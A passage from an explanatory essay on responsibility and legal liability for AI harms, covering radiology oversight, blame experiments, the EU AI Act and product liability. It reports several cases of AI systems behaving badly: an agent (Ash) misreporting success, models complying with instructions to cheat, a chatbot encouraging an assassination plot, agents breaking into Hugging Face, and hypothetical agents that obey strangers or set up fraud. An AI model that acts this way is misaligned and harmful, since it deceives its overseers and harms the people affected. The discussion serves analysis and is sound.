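In the hospital, the broader reasons mostly concern how to balance missed cancers against false alarms. If the hospital decides that missed cancers matter more and has the developer lower the threshold, the network will respond to the hospital's reasons. The radiologist who approves individual results usually can't change the threshold. She may correct some of the network's mistakes, but her review doesn't make the network more responsive to those reasons.

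Herman Veluwenkamp worries that we can't use the tracking requirement to identify who is responsible. Some moral reasons, such as the reason not to run people over, may apply to everybody, so a car that responds to such a reason isn't thereby under any particular person's control. If he is right, we can use tracking to judge whether a system behaves acceptably, but we need tracing to find the person who should answer for it.

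### Overseeing an AI agent

Approving each decision is even less practical with an AI agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose most of the benefit of having an agent if she had to approve every action, but she may notice a problem too late if she looks only at overall results. For example, the agent might have a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week turn away mostly her own students, whom she has a duty to supervise.

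The paper proposes that the supervisor do much of her oversight before the agent starts. She would write down what it should achieve, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she would look for patterns in its actions and revise these instructions. In reply to Veluwenkamp, the paper argues that the reasons in the instructions come from her roles as a supervisor and a member of her institution, so it is clear whose reasons they are.

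If the agent causes harm, who has to answer for it depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who has to answer |
|---|---|
| The instructions left out her duty to her students. | The research leader |
| She didn't check what the agent had done. | The research leader |
| The software couldn't represent her instructions properly. | The developer |
| The agent didn't follow them. | The developer |
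| She took proper care, but harm happened anyway. | The research leader, though she isn't to blame |

More than one of these can apply to the same harm, as in the mailbox case. Checking an agent's own account of what it did isn't always enough, since Ash wrongly reported success.

The paper acknowledges that written instructions and regular checks can become a ritual that only looks like control. It recommends postponing high-risk uses of agents that people can't oversee properly, and says today's agents probably don't meet that standard. Its account of responsibility is fairer than one that blames the nearest person, because it bases the research leader's responsibility on what she could have done beforehand and doesn't require her to have caught every bad message. But it covers only a single person in charge of agents, so it would need further work before a hospital could use it to divide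 responsibility among its managers and staff.

### The European rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and overrule its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

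These duties fall on organisations, and neither article explicitly transfers their responsibility to a reviewer who approves an output. The articles also rule out oversight in which an untrained employee just clicks "approve". It is less clear how much awareness of automation bias will help if people can't notice the bias in themselves.

None of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical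 devices among these products, so the 2028 date would apply to the hospital's network.

### When the reviewer is responsible

A radiologist can fairly be held responsible for approving the network's results if the hospital has given her a real chance to disagree with them.

| What she needs | What this means in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Time | She can read every scan she signs. |
| Information | She sees the scan, the patient's history and the network's error rates for that kind of scanner. |
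| Skill | She can diagnose such scans without the network and knows where it tends to fail. |
| Authority | She can overrule the network without a penalty or a long form to fill in. |
| Protection from automation bias | The hospital has checked that its radiologists notice a reasonable share of the network's mistakes. |

To protect against automation bias, Pesapane advises radiologists to reach their own conclusion before they open the AI's output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The hospital could then count how often the AI led a radiologist to abandon a correct diagnosis and how often it helped her correct a wrong one. A hospital that bought the AI to save radiologists' time may not want to spend time on this. But if nobody reads the scans independently, the hospital can't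 expect a radiologist's signature to be much of a safeguard.

If a radiologist has everything she needs and signs without opening the scan, she is to blame for her carelessness, much as Vasquez was. If she knows that ten seconds isn't enough and signs thousands of reports without objecting, she may share the blame with the managers who set her schedule, depending on how free she was to refuse. In either case she is responsible for her own review. The developer is still responsible for the threshold, and the hospital for its decision to use the network.

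## Whom do people blame when a model causes harm?

A jury might blame a radiologist who had ten seconds per scan, even though that may be unfair. Psychologists usually study whom people blame by giving them a short story about a harm and asking them to rate how much everyone involved is to blame.

### The overruled flag

In a 2025 study, mock jurors considered a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied what the jurors heard about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the lung cancer results.

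| What the jurors heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the cancer too | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and here is how often its "clear" results are wrong | 56.4% |
| The AI found the cancer | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and here is how often its flags are wrong | 73.1% |

Jurors were hardly more lenient toward the radiologist when an AI had made the same mistake, but they were considerably harsher when the AI had got it right. Telling jurors the AI's error rate made more difference in the brain bleed case. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong (Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025)).

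The jurors weren't necessarily being unfair, since a flag is a warning and suggests that the cancer was visible. But jurors already know that the patient had cancer. A radiologist in our hospital who looks at a flagged scan knows only that 91% of the network's flags are false, and her lawyer would want the jury to know that too.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a follow-up study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who disagreed with an AI that had correctly flagged a brain bleed. As a result, the patient received a drug that worsened the bleeding and suffered permanent brain damage. Some jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result. Others read that she had looked at it alone first and then again with the AI's result. Fewer jurors in the second group sided with the patient. She made the same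 mistake in both versions, but the jurors were judging whether she had met her duty of care, and reading a scan twice is more careful. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to let radiologists reach their own conclusion first.

Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and have to persuade one another, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a courtroom.

### When a person and a machine both fail

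Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied cars with two drivers, each a human or a machine, where one was in charge and the other could step in. In some stories, the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the other fails to intervene, so both make a mistake. When one driver was human and the other a machine, people consistently blamed the machine less. When both were human or both were machines, people blamed the two drivers about equally, so the difference doesn't come from which one was in charge.

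Similarly, Uber's software and Rafaela Vasquez both failed in the Tempe crash, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez. That doesn't prove the prosecutors shared this tendency, because she had also broken a rule by watching her phone.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) includes people further from the accident. In two experiments, 780 participants read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. They rated the AI, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board. It made little difference whether the nurse had to authorise every decision or only step in when necessary, although lawyers and scholars focus heavily on that distinction. Removing her from the process had a very large effect on her rating, presumably because she could no longer have prevented the death.

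The second experiment also varied whether the system met the two requirements of meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. When it didn't, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they didn't blame the nurse less. The increase was modest, since the system's design accounted for only about 2% to 3% of the variation in those ratings. People seem to notice bad design, but a nurse or radiologist who works with a badly designed system can't count on being blamed less. This roughly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

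People can hold a machine partly responsible even when it doesn't make the decisions. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes research led by the philosopher Louis Longin on AI assistants that only give their users information. Participants divided responsibility between the user and the AI assistant, but not between the user and an instrument without AI.

### Blame without duties

People who call an AI "responsible" may not mean that it is to blame, so Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about eight senses of the word separately. They used real cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. They ran two experiments, each with about 200 Americans, and each participant read eight cases. In the first experiment, a judge followed the advice of either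 an AI program or another human judge. In the second, the AI or a human judge made the decision alone.

Participants were more inclined to say that humans had the task, authority, skills and obligation to protect defendants' rights or prevent new crimes than that AI programs did. But they rated humans and AI about equally for causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. They agreed most strongly that the decision-maker or adviser, whether human or AI, should justify the decision.

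It is odd to give someone fewer duties but just as much blame. We wouldn't normally blame a clerk for a burglary if locking the safe was never her job. Lima and colleagues suggest that people begin by asking who caused the harm, and in these cases the AI and the human had caused it equally. Participants didn't blame either very much, and blame and compensation received the lowest ratings of all. The low ratings may be specific to bail, where a crime committed after release is mostly the defendant's own fault. The participants were younger than Americans in general, and 59% called themselves liberal, compared with about a third of the country.

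The philosopher Hyungrae Noh argues that people have a duty to monitor AI systems and to modify, disconnect or delete them when necessary, even if nobody intended or foresaw the harm. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, Noh extends this duty to AI systems that are autonomous enough. Lima and colleagues' participants did roughly the opposite, sharing blame between humans and AI but leaving most of the duties with humans. They seem to be right about the duties. Someone the hospital assigns to check the network every month will probably do it, but giving the network a duty to check itself achieves nothing until an engineer builds the check.

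### Less anger at an algorithm

April, the job applicant whom a biased model ranked last, might get less public sympathy than if a recruiter had ranked her last. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based their stories on a CV-screening program that Amazon developed, which marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Participants read that either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had systematically given women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 61 at the algorithm's actions and 73 at the human's.

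That result comes from 770 Americans. A first sample of 240 showed no significant difference, so the researchers recruited more people. Adding people after checking the results can make a chance result look real, but five further experiments found the same effect, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain, where it was smaller.

Bigman and colleagues explain the difference by motive, since people are less likely to think that an algorithm is prejudiced. In one experiment, participants were as outraged at an algorithm as at a human when told that its programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly. They were much less outraged when told that the company was run by women and paid everyone equally. Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the effect. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI were, if anything, less outraged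 at the algorithm.

Motives may also explain the contrast with the bail study. A judge who releases the wrong person has usually just made a mistake, so it matters less whether the decision-maker can have bad motives.

It is less clear that a company can protect itself by using an algorithm. In one experiment, participants were more outraged at a company that screened CVs by algorithm than at one that used a human (24 against 11 out of 100), even before they heard of any discrimination. After they heard of it, the ratings were 65 and 60, which isn't a significant difference. In another experiment, 225 men found the company less liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had (49 against 67). But the researchers had asked about *intentional* discrimination and explained that it requires intent, so the men may simply have been applying the law.

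Giving an AI human-like traits, such as a name and personality, may shift blame from its developers to the AI. In experiments described in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, the researcher sometimes gave an AI a name, age, height and hobby. People blamed an AI more when they thought its mind was more like a human's, and when they had to divide the blame, they gave less of it to the company. Bigman and colleagues found a weaker effect. Describing the algorithm as human-like made people think it was more prejudiced but didn't make them more outraged.

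### The retribution gap

John Danaher adds a claim about human psychology to the arguments for a responsibility gap. He argues that when something causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them, even if nobody deserves it. He calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

Danaher expects several bad consequences. People may punish a careful engineer, or blame the machine when they should blame a careless one. Companies may encourage them to blame the machine. If courts keep refusing to punish anyone, people may lose trust in the law, or they may give up the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Giving it up would please opponents of that idea but worry those who, like Danaher, think it is right.

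Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested part of this argument with 307 participants from the United States, Japan and Germany. They used Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In their version, General Smith sends out the aircraft. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the rest read that it was an AI called EMEX2.

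Participants' average rating of the AI's moral responsibility was above the middle of the seven-point scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. If they had thought as Sparrow does, they would have given both the AI and the general low ratings. They held Woods, the human pilot, more responsible than the AI, but they held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods. These differences roughly offset each other, and when Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two stories.

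Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems. Their figures support this only in the sense that the general who sent the AI was blamed less than Woods was for dropping the bomb himself. The general was blamed more for sending the AI than for sending Woods.

The results show that people look for someone responsible even in a case that philosophers invented to show that nobody can be. Kneer and Christen asked only about responsibility, so the results don't show that people want to punish anyone. Kneer and Christen also point out that psychologists disagree about whether people punish mainly for retribution or for the social benefits of punishment. A thorough inquiry could satisfy a hospital patient who mostly wants to keep the same thing from happening to anyone else, even if the inquiry found nobody to blame.

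### What delegation does to the person who delegates

People can also use a machine to avoid feeling guilty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants roll a die ten times and paid them one cent for each point reported, whatever the die had shown. Some participants reported the results themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine and could instruct it in only one way.

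| How participants reported their rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

This experiment had 597 participants. In another with 801, people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in much the same way. Köbis and colleagues think most people don't like to see themselves as cheats. People can avoid this when they turn a dial towards profit, because they don't have to spell out the cheating as they would in a rule like "if the die shows one, report six".

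However, these people can't plausibly claim that they didn't know what they were doing. When the researchers showed the sets of examples to a separate group, most people in that group correctly predicted how a machine trained on each set would behave. The dial's effect was probably predictable too, since the machine could increase the profit only by misreporting the rolls. Under the knowledge condition, the participants are responsible for the cheating even though they left the details to the machine.

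AI agents usually take instructions in ordinary language, which can also be vague. But when 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for any cheating, by the writers' own account. There was no significant difference between the two kinds of agent, so people don't always ask for more dishonesty from machines than from humans. Perhaps people find it harder to ignore that they are asking for dishonesty when they have to put the request into words.

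When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time, but human agents often refused, even though they earned more by complying. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each request stopped the models most effectively, but a developer would have to write a separate ban for every task. Newer models have since replaced all four. The stakes were only a few cents, though Köbis and colleagues also ran a version about tax evasion.

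Suppose a hospital manager demands a shorter waiting list by Friday and doesn't want to know how it's done. An AI agent might delete patients from the list without comment, where a clerk might refuse. If it does, the manager is to blame for more than poor supervision, because she left the method open to avoid asking for something she knew was wrong.

### Can a survey show who deserves blame?

These experiments can help a hospital predict whom patients will sue and whom the public will scapegoat. They can also help lawmakers, since people may not comply with rules on responsibility that seem arbitrary to them, as *In the loop, out of sync* points out. But the experiments don't establish whom people should blame. Medieval French courts tried pigs for killing children, and a survey at the time might have found broad public support for punishing the animals.

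Oimann and Tollon describe a dispute in which one side believes that the practice of holding people responsible comes before the facts about responsibility. If that side is right, people who hold an AI pilot responsible may be starting to change what responsibility is, rather than making a mistake.

But ratings capture only part of a practice, which also includes asking for explanations, accepting excuses and withdrawing blame that rested on a mistake. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may blame the AI because they wrongly credit it with malicious intentions. If so, our practice requires them to reconsider once they learn that it has no such intentions. Kneer and Christen also mention the possibility that people talk about a machine's intentions as a mental shortcut, without really believing in them. In that case, we can learn little about the practice from the ratings.

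Public judgments can still count as evidence. Da Silva defines a responsibility gap partly by our robust convictions about cases, and experiments can help test how robust those convictions are. The mock jurors had good reason to become more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates, because those rates bear on whether the radiologist was careless. A judgment that changes because an AI has a hobby deserves much less weight. The weaker outrage at biased algorithms is somewhere in between. People are right that an algorithm doesn't dislike women, but April has lost the job either way, and the developer who never tested for bias is just as careless even though the software has no motives.

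Attitudes may also change soon. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both mock-juror studies, told Penn State that perceptions of AI and human liability are "evolving quickly along with the technology". Most participants in these experiments were judging cases involving strangers. Bigman and colleagues note that people who suffer discrimination themselves may react differently, and the same could be true of patients whose cancer a network has missed.

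## Who is liable in law?

A court can order someone to pay for a harm without finding that they deserve blame. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), England's Court of Appeal held a learner driver liable after she hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. She had done her best, but the court held her to the standard of a competent driver. Lord Denning, one of the judges, accepted that she wasn't morally at fault, but thought the loss should fall on her because she had insurance.

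The law can fairly hold someone liable without moral fault, because whoever benefits from a risk can reasonably bear its costs and can often spread them through insurance or prices. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to have controlled the particular harm, so a developer could owe a patient money even if Matthias were right and nobody was morally responsible for her missed tumour.

A person who sues, the claimant, usually takes one of three routes.

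| Route | What the claimant must prove | Where an opaque model makes proof hard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused her harm. | Showing that more care would have changed the model's output |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect harmed her. She often doesn't need to prove carelessness. | Showing that a wrong output came from a defect, since even a good model makes some errors |
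| Vicarious liability | An employee, or someone in a similar position, wronged her in the course of their work. | Finding a person who did wrong when only the model made a mistake |

### Negligence

California's general rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, is that people are liable for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, it is careless to omit a precaution that would cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

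Suppose the hospital could have radiologists reread the 1,784 cleared scans from its old machines. At five minutes a scan and €150 an hour, this would cost about €22,000 a year. If it would catch one more cancer a year on average, and a court would value the harm of a late diagnosis at €100,000, the hospital is negligent if it doesn't do it. Rereading the other 7,128 cleared scans would cost about €89,000, and the hospital knows of no missed cancers among them, so skipping that check is easier to defend. (The prices are invented, and courts rarely calculate so explicitly.)

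Nobody needs to look inside the network to apply this test, but causation is harder to prove. Suppose the developer carelessly used too few scans from old machines in training, and better training would have reduced the missed cancers from two to one. Each of the two patients can show only a 50% chance that better training would have helped her. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so both patients may lose, although the developer's carelessness caused one of the misses. (Some courts award partial damages for a lost chance.)

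An engineer could improve on that figure by properly retraining the network several times and running each patient's scan through the new versions. We can't do anything similar with a tired radiologist. But the engineer would need the developer's data and software, so secrecy may be a bigger obstacle for the patient than the network's complexity.

Sometimes the claimant doesn't have to explain the model's mistake. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't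 taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but they seem unlikely to accept the airline's defence.

### Defective products in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, under which it was unclear whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly includes software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026.)

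A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It isn't obvious whether a network that misses 2 cancers in 100 is defective. The developer can argue that it published the error rate and that nobody was entitled to expect perfection. The patient can cite a clause that requires courts to consider any failure of a product to prevent damage if that is its purpose. She would have a stronger case if the developer had promised a 98% detection rate on all scanners and the network found only 90% of cancers on old ones.

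The Council of the European Union acknowledges in the directive's introduction that injured people have had trouble gathering evidence as products have become more complex. Under the new rules, a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the developer does, but technical complexity such as the opacity of a model still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her harm, is likely. The court must then presume whichever she couldn't prove, unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

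The developer has a defence against liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Its own engineers' knowledge is irrelevant. The defence fails if, for example, a network identifies the hospital an X-ray came from instead of detecting pneumonia, and a test on another hospital's X-rays would have revealed this.

A developer also can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if the defect came from software or updates under the developer's control. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning. These rules would make it hard for the maker of Matthias's lifts to avoid liability by arguing that the lifts had changed their own settings.

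But the executive who missed her meeting couldn't claim under the directive, because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for any professional purpose. A healthy patient could claim if a defective network led to a biopsy that injured her lung, but probably not if it only caused her a few frightening weeks. April couldn't claim for losing a job. A business whose AI agent erased its customers' messages couldn't claim either, because only individuals can claim and the data were used professionally.

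In the United States, courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of talking to its chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

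### The Tesla verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

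Her family and Angulo argued that the car lacked three safety features: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, asking whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

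The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The brief adds that a car that brakes for obstacles outside its lane may also brake for imaginary ones and cause a collision. This trade-off is real and resembles Uber's worry about false alarms. The brief's point that the other features were uncommon in 2019 is weaker under the second test, because a design can be reasonable before most companies adopt it. Cadillac already sold a system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways.

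In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled and wasn't a defendant, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains, but the jury still had to assign him a share. The jury set total compensation at $129 million, according to Michigan Public (2025).

| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
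|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | about $59m | $70m | $129m |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.5m | $23.1m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages | | | $200m |
| Tesla must pay | | | $242.6m |

Punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, make up more than four-fifths of the sum. Without them, Tesla would owe a third of the compensation. Under the new European directive, by contrast, a manufacturer liable for this crash would owe the victims the full $129 million, because another person's mistake doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes. The manufacturer could then seek a contribution from the driver if national law allowed. Similarly, the developer of a defective lung cancer network couldn't reduce what it owes a patient by showing that a radiologist should have caught the error.

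Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. A limit of three times the full compensation would be $387 million and would not reduce them. The appeal was still pending in July.

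Secrecy was a problem in this case too. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist.

### Acting through someone else

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. If a radiologist carelessly misses an obvious tumour, the hospital has to pay. If the hospital replaces her with a network that misses the same tumour, there may be no employee at fault, and the network can't commit a wrong because it isn't a legal person. The patient then has to prove that the product was defective or that the hospital was careless in using it.

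This means a hospital could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, which seems unfair to patients. The law could instead treat a network's mistake like an employee's whenever a radiologist would have been negligent to make the same mistake. The hospital could still try to recover the damages from the developer.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software company can act on behalf of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. Workday argued that it only supplied the software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly let its software reject applicants. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf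 of other applicants aged 40 or over. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

If Workday can be liable in this way, April might be able to sue the developer of a biased model as well as the recruiter. American law also lets some applicants challenge a practice that disadvantages a protected group without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. She could start her case with the shortlisting rates, without knowing how the model produced them.

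### "The AI did it"

California law now rules out the most obvious form of Matthias's argument. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The rule, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025).

The law is simple, but probably less powerful than its simplicity suggests. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other basis for liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). If an agent erases a customer's messages, the law bars its owner from arguing that the agent acted on its own, so he has to talk about what people knew instead of what the machine is. He can still argue that nobody could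 have foreseen that the agent would obey a stranger, which is much of what Matthias had in mind.

The European Commission proposed a broader law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue for compensation outside a contract, as April might. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed that the defendant's fault caused the harm unless the defendant proved otherwise, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and did so that October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes the background.

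The debate has since revived. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act is mostly about preventing harm and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation.

Liability for harm during testing is another gap. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible when an agent causes harm before its commercial release. In one such incident, which Stanciuc mentions, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Victims in such cases would have to rely on national law, because the product liability directive exempts a manufacturer that hasn't yet put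 the product on the market or into service.

### Duties before any harm

Other laws apply even if nobody has been harmed. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarises the first two laws below, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the third. The White House's dates come from *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

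| Rule | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
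| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

These rules are for the largest developers. The RAISE Act's duties, for example, apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and six companies agreed to the White House's deadline. Probably none of the four would apply to the maker of a lung cancer network.

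The rules don't entitle victims to compensation, but they can help victims win a lawsuit. An audit or incident report may show that a developer knew about a danger, which makes it harder for the developer to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In Europe, a claimant who shows that a product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent her kind of injury doesn't have to prove the defect separately. Postponing the AI Act's rules for medical devices to August 2028 therefore also delays some of the help patients might have had in court.

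### Crimes that nobody intended

Serious crimes usually require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has organised a pyramid scheme, hiring people online to set up the company and run its meetings. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, the law doesn't recognise intent in software, and the people the agent hired may not have known what they were helping with.

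An old rule about "innocent agents" deals with part of the problem. In an English case that Krook retells, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder and his wife was not. Likewise, a user who deliberately gets an AI agent to organise a robbery is guilty even if the agent hires a driver who knows nothing about the plan. But the rule doesn't help if nobody intended the crime.

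Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds the party clearly liable in only one of the 20 cases. In nine the party is not liable, and in the other ten liability depends on what the party knew or intended. These counts make the gap look bigger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, and one guilty person is enough to prosecute a crime. Some offences, such as the negligent homicide Rafaela Vasquez was charged with, require only recklessness or negligence. A user who gave an agent a credit card and a vague order to make money, and then ignored signs of fraud, might be guilty of such an offence.

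The gap is clearer when a machine encourages a crime. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied, "That's very wise." He was arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that Chail acted partly because the chatbot encouraged him. According to Krook, a human friend who gave the same answer would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

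Krook proposes strict criminal liability for users, and for the people agents hire, when they take commonly known risks. Criminal liability without fault is harder to justify than a duty to pay, because a conviction condemns the person as well as penalising them. Strict liability may not be necessary, since someone who ignores a commonly known risk is already at fault, and an offence of recklessness or negligence could cover much of the same conduct.

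### What compensation leaves open

If nobody is liable for a defective product, or the liable company is insolvent, the European directive allows countries to pay victims from a special fund. Such a payment can replace a patient's lost income, but she may still not know why the hospital relied on the network. The payment also doesn't mean that anyone is to blame, just as the learner driver's liability didn't mean that she was a bad person.

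New Zealand has for decades handled compensation separately from investigations of treatment. Since 1974 a public scheme has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and injured people generally can't sue for compensation. Patients who want their treatment investigated can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner. Under a system like this, a patient could receive money quickly and also get an explanation, without having to prove that anyone was careless.

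Lawsuits can also provide answers, though some provide more than others. Moffatt got little money but a published decision explaining why the airline was wrong. Garcia's settlement ended her case without a verdict on the company's conduct. In the Tesla case, the jury examined the company's choices and awarded punitive damages as well as compensation, so its verdict also expressed blame. Strict liability makes it easier for victims to get compensation but gives the court less reason to ask whether anyone was careless.

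The lorry driver in Kiener's argument would still owe the parents a conversation after his insurer had paid them, and the hospital would owe its patient one too. If everyone at the hospital took proper care, compensation and an honest explanation may be all the patient can fairly demand. But if a manager never opened the test report, a quick insurance payment could keep the patient from finding out. That is a good reason to investigate serious errors even when nobody sues.

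## What must developers do to take responsibility?

Even after an insurer has compensated a patient for a missed tumour, many people would feel that somebody should take responsibility. People who were at fault can do this by admitting it and putting things right. It is harder to see what people who did nothing wrong would be taking responsibility for.

### Close enough to owe something

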